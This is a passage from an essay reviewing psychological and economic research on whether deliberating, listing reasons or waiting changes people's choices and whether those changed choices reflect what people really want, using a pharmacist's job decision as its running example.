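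The students sorted themselves into these groups, which probably weakens the usual reading further. Someone who writes down the case against a Monet and takes it anyway is probably very fond of it, and the reason-writers who took paintings had rated them higher beforehand, at 8.5 against 7.9. One would expect them to be more satisfied later. Some of them may have switched from one painting to the other, a change this split cannot detect. The Monet's share of the paintings was almost identical in the two groups, but switches in opposite directions would cancel out.

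Writing reasons may instead lower satisfaction whichever option a person chooses. Carmon and colleagues' idea that people grow attached to options they dwell on would explain this, since a student who has listed the attractions of five posters may miss the four they didn't take. Or people may get less pleasure from things they chose analytically. In *Intuitive Choices Lead to Intensified Positive Emotions*, participants imagined hiring a data manager, choosing a university and picking a lodger, and they expected to be more satisfied with a good result if they had chosen by intuition. But such expectations are weak evidence, and people in a later study of posters expected the opposite.

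Asking the students three weeks later to rate all five posters again and say which one they would take now would have tested the theory better, because it would have shown whether their old preference had returned. Wilson and colleagues suppose that the students had forgotten their reasons by then. If those reasons had been facts about a job, forgetting them would make a return to the old preference weaker evidence for the theory, but the students had learned no new facts about the posters by writing.

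Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the poster study in the decades since. The study is fairly good evidence that writing out reasons can change what people pick, and weaker evidence that people are less satisfied afterwards. It offers very little evidence that people revert to an earlier taste and regret the changed choice in particular.

### Whether not thinking works better

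Analysis may have moved the students towards humour by delaying their choice, rather than by making them put feelings into words. Martiny-Huenger, Bieleke and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses*, argue that thinking delays a choice, and that during the delay the first response weakens and others catch up. They cite experiments in which three- and four-year-olds made fewer impulsive mistakes after a delay of a few seconds, even when a mild distraction kept them from working out the right answer. In their own three studies, 175 students chose between a small sure payment and a gamble. People usually gamble more when the outcomes are described as losses, but students who had planned to think carefully about each decision were less affected by the description.

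Applied to the posters, this means that most students initially preferred a painting, and the only alternatives were humorous posters. Delay alone can't explain the change, because the comparison students spent the same amount of time writing about their degrees and nearly all still took a painting. But the argument is a good reason not to read too much into the direction of a change. If the students had initially preferred the cat posters, the same exercise might have led some of them to choose a Monet, and the researchers might have concluded that analysis improves taste.

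The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues went much further than Wilson and argued that people make complicated decisions best when they don't consciously think about them. They showed people 48 statements about four imaginary cars, one at a time. The best car had nine good features out of twelve, two others had six, and the worst had three. Some people then thought about the cars for four minutes, while others solved anagrams. In one early experiment, 60% of those who had solved anagrams chose the best car, compared with 25% of those who had thought about the cars. Dijksterhuis proposed that the unconscious mind had kept comparing the cars during the anagrams, and that it could handle far more information than conscious thought.

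With four cars to choose from, people would score 25% by guessing, which should raise suspicion about the thinking condition. People in that condition could not look at the information again, so they had to work from what they remembered of 48 statements, and for much longer than they seem to have needed. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, noticed that in all but one of the studies that found an advantage for distraction, the people who thought consciously had done no better than chance. Of the 55 published experiments they counted on the quality of such choices and judgements, 25 favoured distraction in some form, 26 found no significant difference and four favoured conscious thought.

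Supporters of the theory explained the mixed results by saying that the effect appears only under certain conditions, such as when the statements are grouped by car and the distraction is a word-search puzzle. In *On making the right choice* (2023, first published in 2015), Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues tried to meet all these conditions with 399 students. Each student made one choice after thinking and another after a word search. They picked the best option 58.2% of the time after thinking and 61.9% after the puzzle, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers calculated that this result was nearly eight times as likely if there was no effect as it was if the effect matched what supporters' own studies had implied. Students who could think for as long as they liked took an average of 23 seconds, and those who took longer chose no better.

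The same researchers combined 61 comparisons from published experiments. Distraction had a small average advantage of 0.15 standard deviations, but the significant results in its favour came from small studies. Small studies with unwelcome results often go unpublished, and after a statistical correction for this, the advantage fell to 0.018, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The evidence gives people no reason to distract themselves instead of thinking about a job offer, but it does not show that thinking helps either. It does little to support or undermine Wilson's theory, because the car experiments compared thinking with distraction and did not ask anyone to justify a feeling. They also defined the best car by counting good features, so a cupholder could matter as much as fuel economy. Newell and Shanks report that when researchers, themselves included, asked people how much each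 feature mattered to them, most people chose the option that their own answers favoured, whether they had thought about it, been distracted or chosen at once. A few minutes' thought therefore seems neither to lead people away from what they like nor to bring them closer to it when options are presented as lists of features.

Neither the count of 55 experiments nor the later meta-analysis covered satisfaction with what people had chosen. Giblin, Morewedge and Norton (2013), in *Unexpected benefits of deciding by mind wandering*, tested that with posters. They told some students to think carefully until they had identified the poster they most preferred, and others to let their minds wander until the poster they felt most drawn to came to mind. A third group received a poster at random. All 133 students then had a real chance to sell their poster back, and they rated how much they liked it:

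| | Thought carefully | Let their minds wander | Received one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price for selling it back | $6.58 | $6.71 | $4.67 |
| Liking, out of 7 | 5.69 | 5.67 | 4.01 |

The students who thought carefully and those who let their minds wander took different mixes of posters, but both groups liked their posters equally well. Giblin and colleagues described the procedure to 101 other people, who predicted that the careful thinkers would be clearly more satisfied.

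The result counts against the idea that careful thought leads to choices people endorse more, but it doesn't strongly support Wilson, since the careful thinkers were no less satisfied. Giblin and colleagues point out that they did not ask anyone to list reasons, so their instruction may have produced a milder kind of deliberation. They also measured liking within minutes, whereas the difference in the poster study appeared after three weeks. If careful thought had temporarily changed anyone's taste, there was no time for the old taste to return.

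The researchers had also picked five posters that people in an earlier test liked about equally, so choosing one over another may not have mattered much. They take the low ratings in the random group as evidence that the posters did differ in appeal. But people may like a poster better because they chose it, in which case both groups of choosers would have been pleased with almost any poster. With about 45 students in each of those groups, the experiment could also have missed a real difference in liking of up to about a third of a point.

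### When analysis is likely to mislead

Wilson and colleagues do not claim that people should avoid thinking about their choices. They give a can opener as an example of something safe to analyse, because there are only a few plausible reasons for liking one, such as that it is comfortable to hold and opens cans, and these are probably the real reasons. People go wrong when the reasons they can most easily state conflict with what they feel, which is more likely with a painting or a piece of music. Even then, a false reason does no harm if it supports the same preference, as when someone loves a painting for its mood but thinks they love it for its colours.

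Knowledge of the subject seems to protect people from this effect. Among students who had taken few or no art courses, those who wrote reasons rated the paintings 5.6 on average, against 7.4 in the comparison group. Among students with more training in art, the figures were 6.5 and 6.3. Writing reasons was also associated with a drop in later satisfaction of 0.75 among the less trained students and only 0.16 among the others. The difference between the more and less trained students was not statistically significant by the ordinary test, and the researchers had this information for just 35 people. But Wilson had found the same pattern in political attitudes, which changed after analysis among people who knew little about politics but not among those who knew more. He thinks that knowledgeable people's beliefs about a subject tend to agree with one another, so whichever ones come to mind support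 the same conclusion.

More analysis may not undo this effect. In another of Wilson's studies, people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did it once. Paying attention to a feeling without trying to explain it does not seem to distort it in the same way.

All of this assumes that the original feeling was worth keeping. Wilson and colleagues mention racial prejudice and the fear of public speaking as feelings that people might benefit from unsettling by examining their reasons for them. The pharmacist's inherited distaste for drug companies may be another. If analysis weakens her distaste, Brandt would say that she has got rid of an irrational desire, and the poster study doesn't contradict him.

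Salary, hours and commuting time are easy to list, and they matter to her. What she values about her patients may be harder to write down, so she could give it too little weight when she makes her list. She also knows much less about the company's work than about the hospital's, so her reasons for and against the new job are the least trustworthy on the list. If Wilson is right that the effect of listing reasons wears off, she can protect herself by finishing the list early in the week, putting it away, and answering only if she still wants the same job several days later.

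## The view that people form preferences while they deliberate

Putting the list away for a few days helps the pharmacist only if she already had a preference to return to. She has never had to weigh a salary that would pay for her mother's care against the patients she sees every morning, so she may have no preference between the two jobs until she forms one by thinking about them. Many decision researchers believe this is common, and say that people construct preferences when they are asked to choose.

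Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, illustrate the problem with an experiment on coffee mugs. Some students received a mug and stated the price at which they would sell it back. Others had no mug and stated how much money they would take instead of one. Both groups were choosing between a mug and the same sums of money, yet the median value was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the others. Already having a mug is hardly a good reason to value it twice as highly, but this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. If the students had a price in mind beforehand, at least one group misreported it, but if they made one up when the researchers asked, they had no earlier price to misreport. Wilson and colleagues, by contrast, suppose that people have usual weights, which return when they stop analysing.

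### How the order of reasons can change a choice

People are less patient when they have to wait for a reward than when they can pay to get one sooner. Weber, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice*, explain this with query theory. They suppose that people ask themselves "Why take it now?" and "Why wait?" one at a time, starting with the question that favours whichever option they will get if they do nothing. Recalling reasons for that option makes reasons for the other harder to recall, much as reciting part of a memorised list can block the rest, so the first option ends up with more support.

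In their first experiment, Weber and colleagues offered some volunteers a $50 gift certificate that day, with the option of waiting three months for a larger one. They offered others a $75 certificate in three months, with the option of taking a smaller one that day. Everyone typed out their thoughts before choosing. Judging by the average discount rates, $100 in three months was worth about $76 today to the first group and about $87 to the second. In the first group, 39% of thoughts favoured having the certificate now, compared with 28% in the second, and those thoughts tended to come earlier in the first group.

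People can give sincere reasons even for choices they never made, as in studies of choice blindness, so the volunteers may have been justifying decisions they had already reached. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore told 112 new volunteers which reasons to list first. Half listed them in the order that query theory says is usual, and half in the opposite order. Converting the average discount rates again gives these values today for $100 due in three months:

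| | Deciding whether to wait | Deciding whether to speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Usual order of reasons | $73 | $89 |
| Opposite order | $80 | $83 |

Reversing the order cut the gap from $16 to $3, and it was no longer statistically significant. In *Asymmetric Discounting of Gains and Losses*, Hardisty and Weber (2011) found that the same reversal removed the difference for both gains and losses.

The order of reasons is probably only part of the explanation. When Weber and colleagues took people's thoughts into account in the first experiment, the estimated effect of the question shrank by only about a quarter. In their third experiment, they timed how quickly people recognised typical reasons instead of asking for lists. People who had decided whether to wait were faster than the other group to recognise reasons for taking the certificate now, and slower to recognise reasons for waiting. But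 they took this test after choosing, so the choice itself may have brought supporting reasons to mind.

Someone who thinks that people already have preferences before they deliberate could also accept these results. Perhaps each volunteer had a fixed set of reasons but forgot some of them because of the order in which they considered them. If so, people need a complete list of their reasons, and the choice to respect is the one they make with that list in view. The experiments cannot rule this out, but they do show that a person may need help to find that choice, because even a sincere attempt to think of reasons can produce a one-sided set.

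Weber and colleagues recommend that people think of reasons for waiting before reasons against it, to curb impatience that they often regret. This may be good advice, but judging it requires some standard besides the preferences people form during the exercise, since they form a preference in either order.

### Why two careful deliberations can disagree

The pharmacist keeps her hospital job if she does nothing, so according to query theory she will begin with reasons to stay. If the company had instead taken over the hospital pharmacy, transferred its staff and given them a week to ask to go back, she would probably begin with reasons to work for the company. She could then deliberate for just as long, and as honestly, and reach a different answer.

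Even someone with a perfect memory might not have an exact preference. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, considers a person choosing between a small flat near work and a large one near the countryside. He may know exactly how long each commute takes but have no settled view about how much space or greenery would make up for a longer commute. Thoma grants that he ought to settle on one consistent ranking of flats, because otherwise an estate agent could charge him a fee every time he changed his mind. But several consistent rankings may fit his desires equally well. The precision fallacy is to conclude that, because people ought to have exact preferences, they already have them and an economist can discover them.

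The pharmacist's circular preferences raise the same difficulty. She can remove the circle by reversing any one of the three preferences, but the consistency rule does not determine which one to reverse.

Savage's famous change of mind also depended on the route he took. He had considered two pairs of gambles, which he later described as draws from 100 lottery tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
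|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Savage at first preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. By his own rule, a choice between two gambles should depend only on the tickets where their payoffs differ. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same within each pair, and without them, both choices are between $500,000 for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. Savage found that he preferred the certain sum, so he kept his preference for Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

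Infante and colleagues do not object to this, but they deny that it had to be the right answer. Savage brought in a third choice and trusted his feelings about it more than those about the other two. Someone else might feel surest about Gamble 4, keep it, and switch from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. That person would also have obeyed the rule after careful thought, but would disagree with Savage about both pairs. Thoma suspects that often no fact about a person's attitude to risk makes one of these solutions truer than the other.

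### Whether experts who stop to think avoid the problem

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested whether expertise or encouragement to reflect would make people's judgements less dependent on the order of the cases. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person judged two cases in random order. One was Switch, in which somebody saves five people by diverting a runaway boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. The other was either Push, in which somebody saves the five by pushing a hiker in front of the boxcar, or Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. People rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

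The researchers asked half the participants to think about arguments on both sides, variants of the case and other ways of describing it. These participants also had to wait 15 seconds before they saw the question. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the other participants.

People rated Switch 3.2 on average (slightly good) when they saw it first, and 4.2 (slightly bad) when they had just judged Push or Drop. Order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. Of those who judged Push and Switch, 24% rated them the same when Switch came first and 45% when it came second. Philosophers, including ethics specialists and those who said they already had a stable opinion, were about as susceptible as everyone else. Encouraging people to reflect did not reduce the effect either, although the study was large enough to detect quite a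 small reduction.

Reflection did change what people thought. Only 39% of those who had to reflect gave their two cases the same rating, compared with 54% of the others. Reflection affected ratings whichever case people saw first, but it didn't bring the ratings of the two order groups any closer together.

The same participants also chose between policies for dealing with a disaster. In one version, a disease would kill 800 people, and participants could either save 200 for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. In the first problem they saw, 79% of the philosophers gambled when the options were worded in terms of deaths, and 32% when they were worded in terms of lives saved. Among the other participants, the figures were 83% and 43%. Reflection made no detectable difference here either.

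A possible defence is that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe option sensible under that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people should then have read the second problem the same way. Instead, participants' answers to the second problem moved towards what people chose under the opposite wording, as if the first problem had anchored them.

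This is the best evidence here that order effects can survive reflection, but 98 seconds is a short time to think about a moral problem. The study also did not measure endorsement, because the researchers did not show participants both orders and ask which judgement should stand. Some people may have judged Switch harshly to be consistent with what they had just said about Push. In that case they were reasoning, not forgetting, and deliberating longer from the same starting point might have made them surer of their answer. Judgements about general principles seem to have been steadier than judgements about cases. About 60% of philosophers agreed that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect, whichever case they had seen first, though an earlier study by the same researchers had found that order affected agreement with this principle.

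### The argument against an inner rational agent

Many economists would treat the sellers' mug prices, or the philosophers' gambles, as errors that hide a consistent set of preferences. They try to work out what a person would choose with full attention, complete information and no lapses of reasoning or self-control, and use that to measure what is good for the person. Infante and colleagues criticise this approach, known as preference purification. It closely resembles full-information accounts of a person's good, but its supporters hope to recover the corrected preferences from data about real choices.

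Infante and colleagues think that purification assumes an inner rational agent, a faultless reasoner whose wishes our ordinary psychology distorts. Psychologists try to explain both good and bad decisions, but economists who purify preferences explain only the bad ones and assume that some mental process would produce consistent preferences if nothing interfered.

To test the assumption, Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, who takes cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. This would settle the choice if there were a correct formula for trading health against enjoyment, but they know of no argument that there is one. Without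 such a formula, SuperReasoner can follow his inclination towards whatever is at the front without making a mistake in reasoning, so removing all of Joe's errors would leave his choice as dependent on the layout as before.

They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If two companies sell the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, we can assume that he would rather have paid less. But we have no similar standard for choosing between an apple and a Mars bar. In an experiment they describe, workers chose snacks to eat a week later, and picked unhealthy ones more often in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than after lunch. Although it seems odd for hunger on one day to decide what someone eats the following week, that doesn't make the choice after lunch correct.

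Beck (2023) replies in *The Econ within or the Econ above?* that purification can rest on structural rationality instead of an inner agent. Structural rationality concerns whether a person's preferences fit together, not how the person reasons. This answers the complaint about psychology, but Thoma's objection remains because several sets of preferences may fit together equally well.

Infante and colleagues suggest that economists could stop looking for preferences behind people's choices. One alternative is Sugden's opportunity criterion, under which economists would protect people's opportunity to choose even if their preferences are inconsistent. People who know that their choices depend on context may still want others to respect those choices. On this approach, we would give the pharmacist a week so that she can say yes or no on any day of it, whether or not her answer on Friday is truer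 than her answer on Monday.

This avoids having to guess what she really wants, but it doesn't much help anyone who has to present the options. The cafeteria manager must put something at the front of the counter, and customers can buy the same food whatever the layout. More opportunity can also make people less satisfied with what they choose. Gilbert and Ebert's students liked their photographs less because they could still swap them.

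### Deciding what counts as good reflection

People who want to follow a wiser version of themselves have to decide what would make that version wiser. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist hears about it and wonders whether thinking carefully about his values should include reading it. He may regard the novel as a kind of brainwashing before he reads it, but afterwards he would say it had shown him a better way to live.

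If he ought to value whatever he would value after ideal reflection, he cannot use that standard to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel. He could consult his present attitudes, but these may conflict or not cover such a case. He could ask his wiser self, but he would first have to know whether that self had read the book. Carlsmith concludes that people can imagine wiser selves and give their opinions as much weight as they like, but sometimes have to decide for themselves what to value.

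The altruist might do better to proceed in small steps, taking each one only if he approves of it beforehand. That would protect him from a book he already distrusts. But he might approve of several different next steps, and each would change what he approved of later, so his final preferences could depend on which steps he chose.

### Stable choices and better grounds

Many choices do not depend on how someone asks the question. In the disaster problems, 32% of philosophers gambled when the wording favoured the safe option, and 21% chose the safe option when the wording favoured the gamble. If the wording never pushed anyone away from the option it favoured, about half of them would have chosen the same way under both wordings. Order also affected ratings of Push much less than ratings of Switch, with Push changing only from 5.5 to 5.2. If the company offered the pharmacist ten times her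 salary, she would probably accept the offer regardless of which job she thought about first.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel build on choices like these. They set aside choices people made when something impaired their thinking, and rank one option above another only where the remaining choices agree across contexts. Thoma thinks this approach is more faithful to people with unsettled preferences, because it leaves some pairs of options unranked. The approach implies that a person's considered choices may deserve special respect on some questions but not on others.

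A preference that someone forms while deliberating can also have better or worse grounds. Suppose the pharmacist has no view about the company job until she thinks about it. She could form one by talking to a former employee about the hours, or by reading a recruitment brochure that leaves them out. Both preferences would be new, but only the first would rest on an accurate idea of the job. The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks preferences are more like judgements than feelings, and judgements can rest on false beliefs or bad inferences. Good deliberation may therefore rule out some preferences without leaving only one.

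If people who deliberated in different ways regularly reached the same choice, that would be evidence against the view. Suppose researchers find 200 people with offers like the pharmacist's, and ask 100 at random to begin with reasons to stay and the rest to begin with reasons to leave. If they had to decide that evening, 30 of the first group and 50 of the second would accept. Everyone then gets the same facts and a week to consider both sides. If 41 and 42 accept at the end of the week, the starting point no longer matters much, which suggests that their wants and the facts had already determined the answer for most of them. If the numbers are still 30 and 50, the considered choices of at least 20 people in every hundred depend on where they began.

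Matching totals would not be conclusive, because opposite effects could cancel out. People could also agree because the same persuasive recruiter phoned them all, so a researcher would want to check that people still agree when their information comes from different sources.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results favour the view, since doubling the time people spent did not close the gap. Weber and colleagues' results may be weak evidence against it. They suspect that the volunteers who listed reasons in the opposite order also went through them silently in the usual order. If so, these volunteers considered the reasons in both orders. Their two groups finished only $3 apart, at values between the $73 and $89 that people reached using one order. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the result, each group had only about 30 people, and everyone decided within a single online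 survey.

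## How waiting and extra time change choices

Weber and colleagues' volunteers made their choices within a single survey, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants spent a minute or two on each case. A waiting period gives people hours or days, usually without new facts or instructions about how to use the time. If time alone changes many choices in a consistent direction, that would be some evidence about whether deliberation corrects mistakes.

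Several US states make people wait up to 14 days between buying a gun and collecting it. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate that these laws reduce gun homicides by as much as 17%. The wait may prevent shootings by giving buyers time to reconsider, or only by leaving them without a gun when they want to use one. To isolate the effect of thinking, researchers have to give people the same options after the wait as before it.

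### Dividing up work after an hour's wait

In the online experiment by Imas and colleagues, each task was to count the zeros in a table of 150 ones and zeros, which took about a minute. Participants could do 40 tasks in the first work period, put all of them off until the second, or split them. Someone who put everything off had to do 60, 50, 45 or 40 tasks, depending on the terms. Participants chose under all four sets of terms, then had to follow one of their four choices, drawn at random. Everyone earned $20 and had to stay until the end, so nobody could leave sooner by working early.

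The researchers compared four groups, which differed in when people read the terms, chose and started work:

| Group | Read the terms | Chose | Started work | Average tasks done early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | At the start | At the start | At the start | 30.4 |
| Waiting period | At the start | An hour later | An hour later | 35.4 |
| Commitment | At the start | At the start | An hour later | 31.6 |
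| Delay control | An hour later | An hour later | An hour later | 29.1 |

The immediate group put all the work in the first period in 46% of their choices, and the waiting group did so in 73%. The hour's wait therefore changed at least a quarter of choices, and more if it also led some people to put work off.

The delay-control group, which had the free hour but nothing to think about, rules out rest or getting used to waiting as the reason people did more work early.

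The commitment group provides a test of another explanation, present bias, which is people's tendency to dislike a task more when they must do it now than when it is an hour away. Someone in the waiting group might have decided at the start, while the work was still an hour off, to do it early, and then kept to that plan. If so, the commitment group, who had to make their choice an hour ahead, should have done at least as much work early as the waiting group. They did only 1.2 more early tasks than the immediate group, while the waiting group did 5 more. These figures are rough because each group had only about 30 people, but the difference between the waiting and commitment groups was statistically significant.

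Imas and colleagues think people used the hour to imagine the later work, and that each time they imagined it, the effort felt more real. In a simplified version of their model, a person who feels half the effort after imagining the work once will feel three-quarters of it after imagining it twice. Sixty later tasks then feel like 30 the first time and 45 the second, so doing 40 tasks now seems worse than waiting at first, but better after more thought.

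If this is right, the wait corrected a mistake, and its effect should have been smaller when putting work off did not add to it. The effect was smaller when people had 40 tasks to do either way (3.9 tasks, against 5.2 to 5.7 under the other terms), but the researchers could not distinguish it from zero or from the larger effects. When people chose between 40 tasks early and 35 late, those who had waited were slightly more likely to choose the 35, though this could be chance. These results are weak evidence that the wait made people better at minimising their work, not just keener to start it.

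The laboratory repeat, with 72 people at Carnegie Mellon University, ruled out advice from friends as an explanation. Participants could read or watch videos while they waited, but not use their phones. The wait raised the average number of early tasks from 29.6 to 33.8. Right after choosing, participants also answered puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Those who had waited scored 2.00 out of 3 on the standard puzzles, compared with 1.97 for the others. Waiting had not made people more careful in general, and seems to have affected only the choice they could think about while they waited.

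The researchers gave participants an exit survey, but they don't report asking whether participants thought they had divided the work well. Someone who accepts 20 extra tasks so that she can cook dinner first has not necessarily made a mistake, even though doing fewer tasks for the same pay may seem better. The end of the session would have been a good time to ask, because everyone knew by then what the work had been like.

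### Waiting a day for flour

In their third experiment, Imas and colleagues gave coupons to 258 customers of a small grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A coupon was worth one bag of cassava flour on the first day it could be used, and one more bag for each day the customer waited after that, up to five. Some customers could use the coupon at once, while others had to wait until the next day. Of those who could use it at once, 25% used it on the first day they could and got one bag, compared with 9% of those who had to wait.

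Convenience may explain part of this difference. Customers who could use the coupon at once were already in the shop, and keeping it meant coming back and trusting the shopkeeper to honour it. Customers in the waiting group had to come back anyway. But nearly all of them visited the shop every day, and the difference remained when the researchers controlled for distance from the shop, trust in others and access to food.

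The wait does not seem to have got people more flour overall. Fewer people in the waiting group settled for one bag. But among customers who kept the coupon past the earliest date, those in the waiting group used it 0.73 days sooner on average, which was enough to cancel out that gain. Most people in the waiting group took four bags, which they could do four days after receiving the coupon. By then the other group could get five. Perhaps four days was as long as many families wanted to wait, whatever the coupon was worth. A family that needed flour that evening also had a good reason to take one bag. The researchers do not report asking whether customers were glad they had waited.

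Other experiments give mixed results. Imas and colleagues mention work by Dai and Fishbach in which people chose more patiently when they learned about a choice a month in advance, though they could also have picked up new information during that month. Crosetto and Gaudeul mention a study by Brownback and others in which waiting led people to choose healthier food. But Andersen and others found that time to reflect did not change how people behaved in games where they could share money or cheat.

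### Sharing money quickly or slowly

In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), the psychologist David Rand and two colleagues argued from ten studies that people are generous on impulse and become more selfish when they think. In the main game, each member of a group of four received 40 units of money and decided how many to put into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. If everybody contributed everything, each person ended up with 80 units. But a contributor got back only half of each unit she put in, so each person did better by keeping the money.

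People who decided faster gave more. Scientific American's *Human First Impulse Is Generosity* reported that people who had to decide within ten seconds also gave more than people who had to wait ten seconds first. If this were a general pattern, people would often make the less admirable choice after thinking longer.

*Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined 21 attempts to repeat the comparison. Participants under time pressure gave 0.37 percentage points less of their money than those who had to wait. In the original experiment, those under time pressure gave 8.6 points more.

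However, about 66% of people under time pressure missed the deadline, while 7.5% of the other group answered too soon. When the researchers excluded everyone who had broken the time limits, as Rand and his colleagues had done, people under pressure appeared to give 10.4 points more than the other group.

Excluding people who miss the deadline can produce such a gap even if time has no effect on giving. Suppose that 34 in every 100 people naturally decide within ten seconds and give 60% of their money, while the other 66 take longer and give 45%. If everyone is counted, the time-pressure group and the group that has to wait both give about 50% on average. If a researcher drops the slow people from the time-pressure group, its average rises to 60%, while the waiting group keeps nearly everyone and stays at about 50%. This makes the deadline appear to raise giving by ten points.

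Keeping everyone in the comparison also creates a problem. If only a third of the people under pressure hurried, the comparison will understate any effect of hurrying. *Is intuition really cooperative?* describes an experiment that was designed to get more people to obey the deadline and found that time pressure made people more cooperative. It also notes that 12 earlier studies by researchers outside Rand's group had found no such effect. But in an experiment with 837 people in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, those under extreme time pressure were significantly more selfish than those who had to stop and think. Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues (2020), in *The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited*, combined many experiments and found a positive effect of intuition on cooperation. That effect depended entirely on six experiments that encouraged people to rely on emotion and did not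 limit their time.

A few extra seconds therefore don't reliably make people more or less generous. Even a reliable effect would not have shown which choice people endorse, because these comparisons only measure how much people gave. Someone who stops to think and keeps all 40 units may feel either sensible or ashamed the next day.

### Why slow decisions are often hard ones

Rand and his colleagues began by observing that when nobody told people how long to take, those who took longer gave less. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* criticises inferring how people think from such patterns in response times.

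People generally take longer to choose between options they like about equally. Suppose researchers double the money in a shared pot before dividing it, and most people find contributing attractive. Those who keep their money probably found the choice close, so they would be slow even if thinking had made nobody more selfish. If the researchers divided the pot without doubling it, keeping the money would be the obvious choice for most people, and those who contributed would probably be the slow ones.

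The same problem affects anyone who uses response times to judge whether thinking improves choices. In *Paternalism and Deliberation*, Grossmann (2026) points to a 2018 model by Drew Fudenberg, Philipp Strack and Tomasz Strzalecki that explains why people who decide faster are often more likely to choose correctly. If one option is much better than the other, a person soon notices and stops thinking. If she is still undecided after a long time, the options are probably close, and she is more likely to pick the slightly worse one than someone who decided quickly.

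Comparing quick decisions with slow ones can mislead. Suppose 100 people get job offers. For 50 of them, the offer is so good or so bad that they answer at once, and 45 approve of their answer a year later. The other 50 have close decisions like the pharmacist's and take a week, and 30 of them later approve. Quick answers look better, with 90% approval against 60%. But if only 25 of the people with close decisions would have approved had they answered on the first night, then five more of them approved because they took the week, even though the comparison makes waiting look harmful.

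### Revising a choice without hearing an argument

One way to avoid this problem is to record how the same person's choice changes over time. In Crosetto and Gaudeul's experiments, people bought petrol from two or three offers that showed a quantity and a price but not the price per litre. One offer might be 4 litres for €6, another 5 litres for €7, and the decoy 4 litres for €6.60. People can easily see that the first offer is better than the decoy, but the second is the cheapest per litre.

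Participants had 20 seconds to choose and could change their selection as often as they liked. A computer then picked one of the 20 seconds at random, and each participant got whatever she had selected at that moment, or a random offer if she had not yet selected anything. This gave people a reason to choose quickly and to switch as soon as they noticed something better. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people which rule they had broken before letting them revise, but these participants got no such explanation.

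In the first experiment, with 111 people, the decoy gave the offer it resembled an advantage of up to about 25 percentage points in the early seconds, but this had almost disappeared by the end. In the second, with 198 people, hardly any of them students, the advantage fell to about a third of its peak. Participants often revised their choices, clicking only once on fewer than a third of the screens in the first experiment and on about half of the relevant screens in the second.

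Crosetto and Gaudeul could also distinguish two reasons the decoy's average influence declined: people changed their selections, and slower participants entered the count later. The decoy had less influence on participants who made their first selection late, so adding them would have lowered the average even if nobody had changed a selection. But most of the decline came from people who had already chosen and then changed their selection.

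The direction of the change depends on how much time people get. Crosetto and Gaudeul cite an experiment by Trueblood and others in which decoys became more influential as the time limit rose from one second to five. People seem to need a moment to notice that one offer beats the decoy, and longer to work out that this is irrelevant. A researcher who looked only at those first few seconds might therefore conclude that thinking makes this mistake worse.

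The decoy kept influencing people's choices when the two main offers cost the same per litre. Either choice was then equally good, so people had no mistake to correct. The pharmacist's position may be closer to this case than to the others. If her two jobs are about equally good for her, a week's thought may do little to remove the influence of an irrelevant third offer, and she has no price per litre to check her choice against.

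Nobody asked the petrol buyers later whether they approved of their choices. They could keep or change a selection, so the final one has a weak kind of endorsement, and the price per litre provides an independent standard for judging it. Crosetto and Gaudeul mention a proposal by Ferreira to treat choices that people do not wish to revise as a practical guide to what is good for them. This works well for petrol but would have worked badly for Gilbert and Ebert's photography students, who hardly ever asked to swap a print but liked their prints less when swapping was allowed.

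Breig and Feldman (2019), in *Pre-Analysis Plan for Risky Mistakes and Revisions*, applied a similar idea to risk. They called a choice a mistake if the person would revise it when offered the chance. Participants would use a slider to trade the size of a prize against the chance of winning it, with options ranging, for example, from a 50% chance of $100 to a 75% chance of $50. They would make 50 such choices, by going through 25 sets of options twice, and then get the chance to revise 36 of them. They would only sometimes be shown their earlier choice when revising it.

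In a pilot with 33 people, reminding participants of their earlier choice made them 24 percentage points less likely to change it. Without a reminder, someone who puts the slider in a slightly different place may not know she has changed her choice. Many of these changes were probably between options that people liked about equally, so it seems wrong to call the earlier choices mistakes. Reminders may also have discouraged some real corrections, because people like to appear consistent or because leaving the slider alone is less work.

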